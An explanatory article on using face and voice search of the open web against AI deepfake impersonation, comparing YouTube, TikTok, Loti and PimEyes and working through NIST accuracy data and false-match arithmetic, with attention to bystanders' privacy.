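# Face and Voice Search of the Open Web as a Defence Against AI Impersonation

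## What is biometric search of the web, and why is it offered against AI impersonation?

Biometric search of the web means using software to find a particular person by face or voice in online images, video or audio. Police and border agencies have long searched their own photo databases this way. Several companies now offer the technique to private individuals as a defence against AI impersonation, which is the use of AI-generated or AI-altered images, video or audio to pass as a real person, or to depict that person without consent. Users supply a sample of their face, and the service reports where it appears. They can then ask the site hosting an item to take it down. YouTube searches the videos uploaded to it, Loti searches many sites on behalf of clients, and PimEyes lets anyone with a photograph look for the same face on the open web.

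Biometric search is meant to find deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings that AI has made or altered to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. Maurice Sholas, a New Orleans doctor who treats children with disabilities, learned of one when a friend sent him a TikTok link and asked whether it was him. In *Deepfake Doctors*, a podcast episode from AARP, the American organisation for older people, Sholas described a figure with his face, in a lab coat with his name on it, selling a vitamin supplement he had never endorsed. When he complained to the poster, they added age lines to the figure and changed its teeth. They later blocked him, so he had to ask other people whether the videos were still up. TikTok ignored his report. The account came down within hours of a local reporter's call, but by then the clips had spread to Instagram and X, and a friend's husband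 had bought the product because he thought the man in the video was Sholas.

Sholas might not have found the advert by searching for his name. Such a search matches text such as titles, captions and tags, but the name he spotted was lettering on a coat, and a scammer need not type it anywhere. A copy detector compares each upload with a file that the rights holder has already supplied. It might have caught this advert, because the scammers took the background from one of Sholas's own popular videos, although the moving mouth and the sales pitch were new. A fake generated from a single portrait photograph shares no footage with any existing video.

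A scammer can change anything in the fake except the resemblance, because that is what sells the vitamins. A face search therefore looks for the part that cannot change much without spoiling the fake. The same reasoning applies to voice search, but only when the scammer has cloned the voice. The voice in Sholas's advert did not sound like him, so a voice search would have missed it.

Victims currently find out largely by chance. Dr Perumal, an Auckland eye specialist, told NZ Optics (*Auckland ophthalmologist victim of deepfake video*) that a member of the public alerted her to a Facebook video in which her face and voice promoted a "miracle cure" for glaucoma and dementia. Professor Shaw of the Baker Institute in Australia told InSight+, a medical news site, that a long-standing patient asked him mid-consultation why he kept prescribing a diabetes drug he appeared to have just criticised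 on Facebook. Both doctors learned of the problem because somebody told them, and nobody knows how many victims never find out.

The companies' case for the search rests on this gap. YouTube creators could already request the removal of AI fakes, and YouTube vice president Amjad Hanif told Axios that the new tool serves to "scale that protection" (*YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators*). YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026) describes the purpose as letting people find such content and request its removal. The search adds a way to find fakes, but as Sholas discovered, removal still depends on the platform.

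### How a computer compares faces

A face recognition model turns each image of a face into a template, which is a list of numbers, and compares templates rather than photographs. Developers train the model on many pictures so that two pictures of the same person produce lists close to each other and pictures of different people produce lists far apart. In *Likeness detection* (2026), the trade journalist Luis Rijo describes YouTube's template as a mathematical representation of the face rather than a stored photograph. Voice recognition works similarly, using recordings instead of pictures.

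Comparing two templates gives a similarity score, which should be high for two images of one person and low for images of two people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests these algorithms, explains in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) that the scores are not probabilities and that developers choose their own scales, some running from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000. A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean an 80% chance of a match. The operator sets a threshold, and the system reports a match for any score at or above it.

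A biometric web search is a one-to-many (1:N) search. It has no claimed identity to test, so it compares a probe, the face or voice sample in question, with every template in a gallery, the stored set of N templates. A phone that unlocks on its owner's face performs a one-to-one (1:1) check, which compares one new template with one stored template to test a claimed identity.

The task gets harder as N grows, because every additional template is another chance for a stranger to look similar enough. The false match rate (FMR), *f*, is the fraction of comparisons between two different people that score at or above the threshold. If the comparisons were independent, which is only roughly true, the chance of at least one false match in a search would be 1 − (1 − *f*)^N. With an *f* of one in a million, about 0.1% of searches would give a false match in a gallery of 1,000 people, rising to about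 63% in a gallery of a million.

Which data serves as the probe and which as the gallery depends on the design. In a watchlist scan, such as YouTube's, the gallery holds templates of enrolled people, who gave a sample and asked the service to look for them. Each face in a new video is a probe, and the system discards it if it matches nobody. In a face index, such as the one behind PimEyes, the gallery holds templates of faces the service has already collected from the web, and the customer's photograph is the probe.

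### Two errors and one dial

A one-to-many search can report the wrong person or miss the right one. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people absent from the gallery that still return a match. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for people present in the gallery that fail to return them. In a watchlist scan, a false positive occurs when the system flags a stranger's face as an enrolled person's, and a false negative occurs when it fails to flag an enrolled person's face.

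In this toy example with invented scores from 0 to 1, eight faces appear in a batch of new videos. Four belong to enrolled people and score 0.91, 0.84, 0.72 and 0.58 against their own stored templates. The face scoring 0.58 might be a fake with added wrinkles, like the second version of Sholas. The other four belong to bystanders who never signed up, and their highest scores against anyone in the gallery are 0.66, 0.61, 0.40 and 0.33.

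| Threshold | Enrolled people missed (FNIR) | Bystanders wrongly flagged (FPIR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.65 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.80 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

No threshold gets all eight right. Lowering it catches the wrinkled fake but also returns two strangers, while raising it removes the strangers but misses two real matches. Real algorithms separate the scores far better, but the trade-off remains. According to NIST, operators usually choose a false positive rate they can tolerate, sometimes to limit how many candidates reach human reviewers, and accept the resulting miss rate.

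The right match threshold depends on the harm each kind of error does. If the enrolled person reviews the matches before anything happens, a false positive wastes a few seconds of their time, whereas a miss leaves a scam online, so a low threshold makes sense. The case for a low threshold is weaker when a match can trigger a block without human review, or when the person reading the results is a stranger who has someone's photograph and a grudge against them.

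Neither rate measures whether a video is fake. Face search looks for matching faces, so an enrolled person's genuine clip on someone else's channel is a correct result. YouTube warns users that such footage may appear among their matches. A person or other software must still decide whether AI made the video and whether its subject has good grounds to object.

### What people use the fakes for

Sholas's advert is one of several kinds of AI impersonation, and a web search reaches some of them much better than others.

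Fake endorsements use a trusted person's face to sell something. Full Fact's *How academics are being deepfaked on TikTok and Instagram to promote supplements* traces a series of them in Britain and France, some with links to a single supplement company. Fake investment adverts use celebrities and chief executives in the same way. Because the scammer needs an audience, the video has to be on a public platform, which makes fake endorsements the most promising case for face search. But the advert that used Shaw's face seemed to be targeted at people with diabetes. A service that searches Facebook from outside may never find an advert shown only to selected users, although Facebook itself could.

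Impostor accounts pose as someone for weeks or months. A doctor in Talker News' *Doc claims AI account stole her face and voice* (2026) discovered an account that had taken dozens of her videos and used AI to give her an American accent. Because the pictures were her own, an ordinary copy detector had a fair chance of finding them. Romance fraud is harder to find because a public search doesn't cover what a scammer sends in private messages. The woman in TechRadar's *She thought she was dating Jon Bon Jovi* believed in the relationship for a year and nearly lost her home.

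Sexual deepfakes harm victims even when no viewer believes them, so an "AI-generated" label does little to help. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US federal law, covers only intimate images, not fake politicians or celebrity endorsements (Malwarebytes, *YouTube wants your face to fight deepfakes*, 2026). Victims are often private individuals with no manager or fan base to notice the images for them, so they have more reason than most people to want a face search. They are also at greater risk from a search engine that lets strangers look up their face.

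Political fakes show candidates, officials or reporters saying things they never said. YouTube opened its detection tool to a pilot group of such people in March 2026, and its policy chief Leslie Miller said in Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* that the risks are "particularly high for those in the civic space". Matching a politician's face is easier than judging the video, because YouTube permits satire that uses politicians' faces and a similarity score can't distinguish it from a smear.

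Live calls with a cloned face or voice leave nothing on the web to find. In the case that opens Arshad's *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (2026), the fake voice existed only during a phone call. The same is true when a cloned executive orders a wire transfer or a job applicant uses a fake voice in a video interview. A search might still find the public recordings that a scammer could clone from, but those are genuine and people would not usually want them removed.

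### How much harm

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints related to AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million. These made up about 2% of all complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center that year and about 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. People aged 60 and over accounted for $352 million of the AI losses. The bureau had not published such a figure before (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026), so there is no earlier year for comparison.

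The FBI based the number on complaints filed by victims. A complaint gets the "AI related" tag if it mentions artificial intelligence, and analysts review complaints and adjust the losses as appropriate. The tag covers far more than impersonation, including fraud that uses chatbot-written emails or AI-written messages in thousands of chats. Investment fraud made up $632 million of the total, over 70%, from only 4,356 complaints, or roughly $145,000 each. The FBI does not split that sum between deepfaked celebrities and machine-written messages.

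The count also misses victims who never realised that AI was involved, and the FBI believes there are many of them. It infers this from the gap between the $632 million and the more than $8 billion that Americans reported losing to investment fraud overall. This is plausible, but the gap alone does not prove it, since plenty of investment fraud needs no AI. Dollar losses also reflect little of the harm from sexual and political fakes. Harassment and stalking complaints that mention AI came to 763, with $1.4 million in losses, a figure that captures very little of what those people went through.

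So losses from AI impersonation could be higher or lower than $893 million. The figure does show that AI-related fraud is a large problem, and its breakdown suggests that a web search could matter most for public investment adverts. Distress calls, in which a caller may use a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble, cost victims a little over $5 million by the FBI's count, and no web search would have stopped them.

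### Everybody else's face

These systems can rule a face out only by measuring it first. To determine that the man in the back row of a wedding video is not Maurice Sholas, a system has to find the man's face, compute a template from it, and compare that with the stored template of Sholas. It has to do this for every face in every video it covers, because the fakes are mixed in with real videos.

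YouTube explains on its help page that its scan of new uploads covers the faces of people who have not enrolled, "including adults and children", and that it discards their data immediately. It denies that this amounts to facial recognition of everyone, because the tool can identify only people who signed up. That is fair as far as identification goes, since the system has no stored template to match to anyone else. But it still examines the faces of people who had no part in the decision, on behalf of someone they may never have heard of.

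The operator of a face index cannot know in advance whose face a customer will search for, so it has to compute and keep templates of everyone it finds. A doctor looking for fake adverts and a stalker looking for a former partner can therefore run the same kind of search.

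## How do the services now in use search for a face?

Watchlist scans and face indexes compare templates in the same way. They differ in what they keep and in who starts a search.

In a watchlist scan, the service first adds to its gallery a template of the person who wants protection. It then checks the faces in each new video or image against that gallery and tells the enrolled person about any match. It no longer needs the templates of faces that match nobody, so it can delete them.

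A face search service builds its index with a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and downloads images from the web. For each face, the service stores a template and the address of the page where the face appeared. When a customer uploads a photograph, the service lists the pages with the most similar faces.

The order of these steps decides what a search can find. A face index can return a fake that went online last year if the crawler reached it, but a watchlist scan that examines only new items can't. If Sholas had enrolled in a watchlist scan the morning after he learned of his fake advert, it might have caught later copies, but he would still have had to report the original himself.

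The order also limits whom a search can look for. A watchlist scan can look only for people who have enrolled, while a face index customer can copy a photograph from anyone's social media page and search for that person.

The designs are technically similar. A watchlist scan would become a face index if its operator stopped deleting the templates that matched nobody and recorded which video each one came from.

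### YouTube's scan of new uploads

YouTube calls its watchlist scan likeness detection. To enrol, a person opens YouTube Studio, the site's control panel for people who post videos, and agrees to let YouTube use biometric technology to look for them. They then supply a government ID and record a short video of their face. Approval takes up to five days. Only adults can enrol, and if several people appear on one channel, each must enrol separately.

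The ID check protects both YouTube and the public. Without it, someone could enrol with a former partner's photograph and receive a running list of new videos showing that person. YouTube says in *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* that the check is meant to prevent abuse.

YouTube builds the template from the selfie video and from images of the person's face in videos they have already posted. The extra images presumably help because the selfie video shows the person with only one hairstyle and in one light. When someone uploads a video, the software searches it once for every enrolled face. It does not go back through older videos.

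The software scans children's faces along with everyone else's, but children are too young to enrol. A pupil whose classmates post a fake video of them gets no alert and has to find it some other way.

The scan probably covers private and unlisted videos, including family recordings, as well as public ones. According to PPC Land's *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (2026), a video can receive a complaint about someone's likeness even if its owner has set it to private or unlisted (visible only to people with the link). Strangers can't watch a private video, so they would probably know to complain only if the software had scanned it.

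Matches go into a review list. The enrolled person can filter it by number of views or channel size, then ask YouTube to remove a video on privacy grounds, file a copyright request if the video reuses their own footage, or archive the match and leave the video up. Managers and editors of the person's channel can also see the list and file requests. YouTube's reviewers may see a still from the selfie video to check the face.

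An empty list of matches is hard to interpret, because a creator with no fakes and a creator whose fakes the software missed see the same screen. YouTube tells users that seeing no matches is normal and means only that it has not detected any unauthorised use. The help page directs anyone who finds a missed fake to the ordinary privacy complaint form, which they could have used without the tool.

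Since August 2026, a match can lead to a likeness claim, filed by the enrolled person or their representative, which can block the video completely. The uploader can leave the claim in place or dispute it on one of four grounds: the enrolled person consented, the video is parody, satire or in the public interest, the video contains no AI alteration, or the enrolled person isn't in it. False matches are the most likely reason for a dispute on the last ground. Someone who resembles an enrolled person could have their own holiday video blocked and need to dispute the claim to get it restored.

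A person files the claim, which should prevent most such mistakes. But PPC Land noted that YouTube announced the four grounds without saying how long a dispute would take or whether a person would review every dispute. A claim does not count as a strike against the uploader's channel.

The claims system also tells the uploader more about the victim. In May 2026 PPC Land reported that YouTube did not share a complainant's name with the uploader. Under the changes announced in August, the uploader of a claimed video can see who filed the claim and whose likeness the software detected. Someone dealing with a harasser might well hesitate to file as a result, though a film star with an agent will not be troubled by this.

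### What YouTube keeps

YouTube stores the selfie video, the person's legal name and their template for up to three years after they last signed in. Each sign-in restarts the three years, so YouTube keeps a regular user's template until they turn the feature off or delete their account. When they turn it off, YouTube deletes all three items, although the software may keep finding matches for another day. Details from the ID document also go into the person's Google payments profile, where the person can delete them.

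Some critics worried that YouTube would use the enrolment data for other purposes. Biometric Update's *Google allows biometrics for YouTube likeness detection to be used* (2025) argued that the company had made creators' faces available for AI training by tying the tool to Google's privacy policy. YouTube now says it won't train Google's generative AI models on this data without consent. People can tick a separate, optional box to let YouTube use their face and voice templates to improve likeness detection, and they can withdraw that permission later.

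YouTube's tool counts as a watchlist scan because the company promises to discard bystanders' data. Bystanders cannot check that it does so, because the deletion happens inside YouTube's systems and they never learn that a scan took place.

### From a few celebrities to every adult

YouTube announced in 2024 that it was developing a way for creators, actors, musicians and athletes to find AI-generated versions of their faces (YouTube's *New tools to protect creators and artists*). That December, it promised clients of Creative Artists Agency, a big Hollywood talent agency, early access in return for feedback (YouTube's *Partnering with Creative Artists Agency*).

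Accounts differ on when the first creators got the tool. Rijo notes that his own publication has dated the pilot to 2024 in one article and to February or March 2025 in another, while the news site TechCrunch put it in 2025. The evidence fits 2025 better. When the agency deal was made, testing with celebrities was due to begin early the next year, and YouTube did not name its first creator testers, including MrBeast and the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee, until April 2025.

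Access then widened quickly. In September 2025 YouTube told Axios that everyone in its Partner Program, which shares advertising revenue with established channels, would get the tool over the coming months. The first members received it in October. The pilot for politicians, officials and journalists followed in March 2026. In April YouTube opened the tool to entertainers and their agencies, without requiring the entertainers to have a channel. France Télévisions, the French public broadcaster, agreed the same month to use the tool to protect its presenters.

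In May 2026 YouTube began opening the tool to all creators aged 18 and over. Android Authority's *YouTube will now help you catch AI clones of yourself* (2026) reported that there were effectively no strict requirements for counting as a creator, so almost any adult with an account could apply. YouTube still describes the feature as experimental, and it is not available in every country.

In the autumn, *Made on YouTube 2026* (Stout, 2026) reported that enrolment was coming to mobile phones and that YouTube planned to add detection of speaking voices later in the year to make its matches more accurate. On 4 December, YouTube began rolling out a tool that looks for AI imitations of participating artists' singing voices, according to *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026).

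Opening the tool to all adults is fairer than reserving it for famous people, since a doctor or a teacher can be a target too. Every enrolment also enlarges the gallery, which raises the risk of falsely matching a bystander.

### TikTok's version

TikTok tested a similar tool with creators in the United States in July 2026 and announced a global launch on 20 November, ahead of elections due in Italy, France and Greece in 2027. According to CP24's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026), the tool is for politicians and accounts with many followers, and TikTok is introducing it gradually.

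Users in the American test proved their identity with a live selfie scan and an ID check through Jumio, an identity verification company. Net Influencer's *TikTok Tests AI Likeness Detection Tool, Following YouTube's Playbook on Deepfakes* adds that TikTok says it does not keep the ID documents and uses facial information only to match likenesses and identify possible misuse. Kitson (2026), in *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes*, reports that users then receive notices about suspicious videos and accounts and can report them to TikTok's security staff.

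The screens that TikTok showed to its American testers described the tool as searching AI-generated content for the creator's face. If TikTok picks out the AI-made videos first and looks for faces only in those, most people in ordinary videos never go through the face search, which would benefit bystanders. But the search would also miss any fake that got past the AI filter, and scammers have good reason to leave the AI label off. Neither CP24 nor Kitson reports which step comes first, or what TikTok does with the faces of people who have not enrolled.

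Only public figures can use the tool. Sholas's fake advert first reached him through TikTok, but he could use the tool only if TikTok judged his following large enough.

### Loti's scan of other people's sites

YouTube and TikTok search only the files uploaded to their own platforms. Loti, a company based in Spokane, Washington, has no video platform and searches public content on other sites. It began with software for recognising partly hidden faces and moved into protecting celebrities in 2024.

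TheWrap's *Inside the AI Ground War Against Celebrity Deepfakes* reports Loti's figures: the company examines about 100 million images and videos a day, using 40 AI models across six services. Its methods include face recognition, voice recognition and the detection of impostor accounts. Loti AI's *Frequently Asked Questions* claims much more, that the company's tens of thousands of servers together scan everything uploaded to the internet each day. The two claims conflict, since people upload far more than 100 million pictures and videos a day. The smaller figure is easier to believe, partly because Loti's consent form describes its search as covering publicly accessible content, which excludes private accounts and messages.

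Loti's chief executive, Luke Arrigoni, told TheWrap that his job gets easier as fakes improve. This is true of the matching step. A more realistic fake looks more like its victim, so its template should score higher against the victim's. But better fakes don't help Loti or its clients tell a fabricated clip from a real one.

Loti AI's customers enrol with a live face check. Under its *Biometric Data Policy* (2026), which took effect on 12 November, Loti saves a still image from the check and computes a template from it, which it calls a "face signature". Amazon's cloud computing business processes and stores this data for Loti. Before sending a takedown request, Loti compares the signature with the photograph on the customer's government ID, and it does not keep that photograph afterwards. The policy also covers voices, iris scans and gait, but the consumer app collects only a face.

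Loti deletes the data when the customer closes the account or withdraws consent, or three years after the customer last logged in or paid for a renewal. A subscriber who keeps renewing therefore stays in the gallery indefinitely, even without logging in. Deletion takes up to 30 days, and copies can remain in backups for another 35 days.

When TheWrap spoke to Loti, public figures paid a standard $2,500 a month for unlimited takedown requests. *Likeness Protection for All* (Gutierrez, 2025) announced a free plan for other people, launched in May 2025, with weekly scans and five takedowns a month. A premium plan costs $25 a month. Loti says it can afford the free plan because its monitoring runs continuously however many people sign up. This is plausible because most of the computing goes into finding the faces in 100 million files, including those of bystanders, and working out their templates.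 That work is the same whether the gallery holds ten people or ten million. Comparing the templates takes little computing.

Loti says in its FAQ that members can set rules that start takedowns automatically, but in its biometric policy it warns that face matches may be inaccurate and says that customers review the results first. Without that review, a rule could act on a false match and request the removal of a stranger's photograph. The policy is the more formal document and recently took effect, so manual review is the safer assumption.

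### What Loti doesn't say about bystanders

Loti does not disclose in its biometric policy whether it keeps templates of strangers' faces. The policy defines biometric data as the subscriber's own, so its deletion rules don't apply to anyone else's. Loti AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) is older and covers people who use the company's website or services, so it doesn't cover a stranger in the background of someone else's photograph. Loti says its identity checks protect both members and non-members, but this seems to refer to stopping people from enrolling with someone else's face, which is unrelated to storage.

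Loti tells new customers that they can see where they already appear online and might discover old photographs. A watchlist scan that deleted every unmatched template could not find these earlier appearances for a new customer, because it would have deleted the templates before the customer enrolled. Loti's sales team also runs a preliminary scan on prospective clients before the first meeting.

Loti might get these results by going back over old pages for each new customer, looking people up by name, or using another company's search engine. It might also keep an index of faces. An index would make a large difference to bystanders, but neither Loti's policy nor its FAQ makes clear whether it keeps one. Its customers can search only for themselves or the people they represent, as in a watchlist scan, but Loti may or may not store data as such a scan would.

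### PimEyes and the open index

PimEyes is a face index. It continuously scans the internet for faces and has collected billions of images, according to *No action taken against PimEyes*, a statement by noyb, a European privacy group backing a lawsuit over the service. Results link to the source pages, and paying customers see further details, including how likely a match is to be the same person.

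PimEyes asks users to confirm that they are of legal age and have a legal right to make the search, but a stalker can easily lie. YouTube and Loti check that an applicant's face matches an ID document. PimEyes also looks for suspicious search patterns, and by mid-2025 it had blocked more than 150 accounts for breaking its terms, as Biometric Update's *Pimeyes’ new tool will be able to search billions of faces* (2025) reports. This monitoring can stop a user who runs many odd searches, but it is much less likely to stop someone who searches once to find a woman's workplace.

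PimEyes presents its service as a way for people to learn where their own face appears and to have pictures removed. Its director, Giorgi Gobronidze, told Biometric Update that it works with organisations that fight revenge porn and human trafficking, and the publication confirmed two such partnerships. The argument has some force, because a victim of sexual deepfakes can use a face index to find pictures posted long before she knew to look, which a scan of new uploads would miss. But this works only because PimEyes has indexed everybody, including people who would rather not be in it.

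Gobronidze denies that PimEyes uses biometric templates. He says it holds 3.5 billion "photographic indexes" that describe general visual features such as shapes, colours, contrast and focal length. Noyb says PimEyes does extract biometric data from images and builds a database from it.

One of PimEyes' successes is evidence against the denial. British detectives uploaded a police photograph of Richard Burrows, a child abuser who had been on the run for more than 27 years, and found a picture of him celebrating his retirement in Thailand. A mugshot and a party photograph have little in common in colour, contrast or focal length. To match them, the index must capture features of the face that stay stable across pictures and differ between people. A list of numbers that does this is a template, even if the company uses another name for it.

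Gobronidze has offered two other arguments. He says that processing the biometric data of billions of people would take the energy of a small city. A rough calculation suggests it would take far less. If one graphics processor computes a thousand templates a second, a realistic rate for current models, it would process 3.5 billion faces in about 40 days. At 512 numbers per template and four bytes per number, the templates would take up about seven terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. Finding and downloading the pictures is a much bigger job, but PimEyes has to do that anyway. He also says that the engine can't be perfectly accurate because it doesn't use biometric matching. Biometric matching isn't perfectly accurate either, so imperfect results don't show which method the engine uses.

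YouTube and Loti tie deletion to the customer's account, but most people in PimEyes' index have no account, so there is no obvious point at which to delete their faces. In July 2020, a person who wanted to see and delete their data complained about PimEyes to the Hamburg data protection authority. After more than five years, the authority concluded that PimEyes should have responded to the person's request, but it only sent the company an information letter.

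In July 2025, Gobronidze said that PimEyes would also have a tool for searching billions of online videos live within three months. Video search would make the service far more useful against impersonation, because many of the fakes that sell supplements and investments are videos. It would also let the service find people who have never posed for a picture, since a few minutes of footage from a street or a concert can include hundreds of people who did not know they were being filmed.

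| Service | Design | Whose faces it scans | Whose templates it stores | Who can search for whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Watchlist scan | Everyone in each new upload, including children | Enrolled adults only, according to YouTube | Enrolled adults, for themselves |
| TikTok | Watchlist scan | People in AI-generated posts; unclear for other posts | Enrolled people; unclear for bystanders | Politicians, officials and large accounts, for themselves |
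| Loti | Watchlist scan for customers; storage unclear | Everyone in the public images and videos it reaches | Customers; undisclosed for bystanders | Customers, for themselves or people they represent |
| PimEyes | Face index | Everyone in the pictures it collects | Everyone it finds, though PimEyes denies that its indexes are templates | Anyone, for anyone |

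## How often does a face search pick out the wrong person?

The best face recognition algorithms now rarely pick the wrong person when given a clear, front-facing photograph. A web-wide search can still return many wrong people, because it makes so many comparisons. Suppose Loti checks 100 million files a day for 10,000 customers, and each file shows one face. It would then compare a trillion pairs of templates a day, nearly all of them from two different people. If one in a million of those comparisons produced a false match, the search would return about a million false matches a day.

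None of the four services appears to publish how often its search makes mistakes. The best public evidence comes from NIST, which tests algorithms that companies submit. The pictures it uses are better quality than most of those people post online, so its results are closer to a best case than to a forecast for YouTube or PimEyes.

### How NIST tests a search

Developers send NIST finished software, and NIST tests it on pictures that it keeps private, so no company can train its algorithm on them. This also resembles ordinary use, since customers usually run the software on pictures its developer has never seen.

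*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) describes six sets of pictures: frontal mugshots, side-view mugshots, desktop webcam photos, portraits from visa-style applications, photos from airport immigration lanes and photos from kiosks for registered travellers. In the largest test, the gallery holds one mugshot each of 12 million people.

NIST measures the FNIR by searching for people who are in the gallery, using a different photograph of them, and the FPIR by searching for people who are not. The 2021 test ran 331,201 searches for people not in the gallery, against 12 million mugshots. That is almost four trillion comparisons between different people, enough to measure very rare errors.

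NIST scores the same face search software in two ways, to match the two ways people use it. A detective may want the most similar faces whatever their scores, and will check them by eye. The software then applies no threshold and returns a fixed number of candidates, so a search for someone who isn't in the gallery always returns strangers. An airline boarding gate needs an answer without a human check, so the software returns only candidates whose scores reach a threshold.

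YouTube's scan needs a threshold too, or every face in every video would produce a list of enrolled people. PimEyes is closer to the detective's tool, because its customer gets a list of similar faces and decides which ones belong to the right person.

### What the best algorithms miss

In the 2021 test, the most accurate algorithms ranked the right person first in all but about 0.1% of mugshot searches, even with 12 million people in the gallery. Misses were much more common when the threshold was strict enough that only one in a thousand searches for someone not in the gallery returned anyone. At that setting, the two best algorithms missed between 3% and 5% of the people who were in the gallery, and the other leading algorithms missed more than 8%. In thousands of cases, the software had ranked the right person first, but with a score too low to report.

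This was already a large improvement. The best algorithm was substantially more accurate than any that NIST had covered in its 2019 report.

Algorithms have improved a lot since then. In February 2023, an algorithm from the French company Idemia found 99.88% of people in the gallery of 12 million, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported that the Japanese company NEC had a miss rate of 0.15% at an FPIR of 0.001. By April 2025, NEC had cut its miss rate on the 12 million mugshots to 0.07%, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*.

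The 2025 report of NEC's result gave a miss rate but no false positive rate, and the first means little without the second. In 2021, ID Tech quoted NIST as saying it set the threshold for its headline table so that no more than 0.3% of searches for people who weren't in the gallery returned a match. If NIST kept that setting, NEC's algorithm missed about seven in 10,000 people who were in the gallery and returned a stranger for about 30 in 10,000 who weren't.

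The lowest miss rate has probably fallen again. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in every type of mugshot search, including searches of the gallery of 12 million, though it gave no miss rate. It also said it had cut its errors on visa and border photos by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

These are record results, and a service may use an older or weaker algorithm. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by the lead author of the 2021 test, compares two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while one from 2024 and one from 2025 matched them easily. In the 2021 test, miss rates in a single scenario ranged from a few tenths of 1% to more than 50%.

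So the choice of algorithm matters a great deal, and the services have published little about theirs. NIST charted the false positives of 38 algorithms in slides from December 2025. One is from Clearview AI, which sells face search to police. None is listed under the names of Google, TikTok, Loti or PimEyes, although any of them could license an algorithm from a company on the chart.

### Why a larger gallery produces more false matches

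A bystander passes through a search unmatched only if every one of the N comparisons comes out right. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of that is (1 − FMR)^N, which leaves this chance of at least one false match:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

If N people are enrolled and FMR is the false match rate for a single comparison, the chance that a search returns at least one false match is almost exactly N × FMR when that product is much smaller than one. In that range, enrolling ten times as many people leads to about ten times as many false matches.

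On a platform with one million enrolled people, a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million would make the tool useless, because about 63% of bystander faces would match someone enrolled. At one in a billion, about 0.1% would, which is still 100,000 bystanders a day if the platform checks 100 million faces daily.

In a smaller example from NIST, a casino keeps a gallery of 500 known cheats and sets its software to an FMR of one in a million. An innocent visitor then has a one in 2,000 chance of matching a cheat, so with 10,000 visitors a day the casino should expect five false alarms daily. Staff can look into five people by taking another photo or checking who they came with, but nobody could do that for 100,000.

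Watchlist scans are prone to false matches because almost no one they check is in the gallery. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid ran one in its shops, and the Federal Trade Commission reported that it produced thousands of false matches. The commission banned the company from using facial surveillance for five years.

Operators usually compensate by raising the threshold as the gallery grows, though how far they can raise it depends on the algorithm. Grother and colleagues calculated that when 0.25% of searches for absent people returned a match from 12 million mugshots, the false match rate (FMR) was about one in five billion. That is nearly 5,000 times lower than the one in a million that Apple claims for Face ID, its system for unlocking phones.

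Beyond that point, the best algorithms of 2021 began to miss many more people. The highest scores between different people overlapped with the lowest scores between two pictures of the same person. The low scores came from poor or old pictures, and the high ones largely from look-alikes and twins. According to Grother, about 0.7% of Americans are identical twins. If one twin enrols and the other posts holiday videos, raising the threshold will not reliably separate them.

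The formula also assumes that an algorithm simply makes N separate comparisons, but NIST warns that not all do. Some adjust each score according to how the probe scored against the rest of the gallery. Others link the templates of similar faces in a network and compare the probe with only a small part of it. For some of these algorithms, the FPIR stays roughly the same as the gallery grows, so the 63% figure would be far too high.

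NIST therefore advises testing the whole search instead of predicting its results from single comparisons. Nobody outside YouTube can tell which kind of algorithm it uses. YouTube and Loti both promise to delete a person's template when they leave, but NIST notes that deleting somebody from a network structure may not be simple.

### How many false alerts one client gets

A larger gallery raises a bystander's risk of a false match, because they could match anyone in it. A single client's expected false alerts don't depend on gallery size, because the system compares their template with each new face only once. Their expected false alerts per day are the number of new faces per day multiplied by the FMR.

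The table below assumes 100 million new items a day, the number Loti says it examines. It also assumes that each item shows one face, that almost none of the faces are the client's, and that the same false match rate (FMR) applies to everybody. The last assumption is wrong, because false match rates differ by sex, age and region of birth.

The highest FMR in the table, 0.00003, is the rate NIST used to set the threshold in a 2019 study of one-to-one checks. Apple claims one in a million for Face ID, and leading algorithms achieved one in five billion on mugshots in 2021. The last two columns show how many alerts would be correct for a celebrity with five fakes a day and for a doctor with one a year, if the search found every fake.

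| False match rate | False alerts per client per day | Correct alerts, five fakes a day | Correct alerts, one fake a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 3,000 | 0.2% | Under 0.001% |
| 1 in a million | 100 | 4.8% | 0.003% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1 | 98% | 3% |
| 1 in 5 billion | 0.02 | 99.6% | 12% |

A setting that is good enough for unlocking a phone would produce far too many false alerts here. If the celebrity received 100 false alerts and five real ones, under 5% of the alerts would be right. With a false match rate of one in a billion, nearly all of them would be right.

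Even at the strictest setting in the table, only about one in eight of the doctor's alerts would be an actual fake, because so few fakes of the doctor exist. A better algorithm can only partly make up for this. As YouTube opens its tool to all adults, the typical user will have fewer fakes than the film stars who first tried it, so a larger share of that user's alerts will be wrong.

But even if most alerts are false, checking them need not be a heavy burden. At a false match rate of one in five billion, the doctor gets about seven false alerts a year, which are worth checking to catch one scam. At one in a million, the doctor would get 36,500 a year and would turn the tool off.

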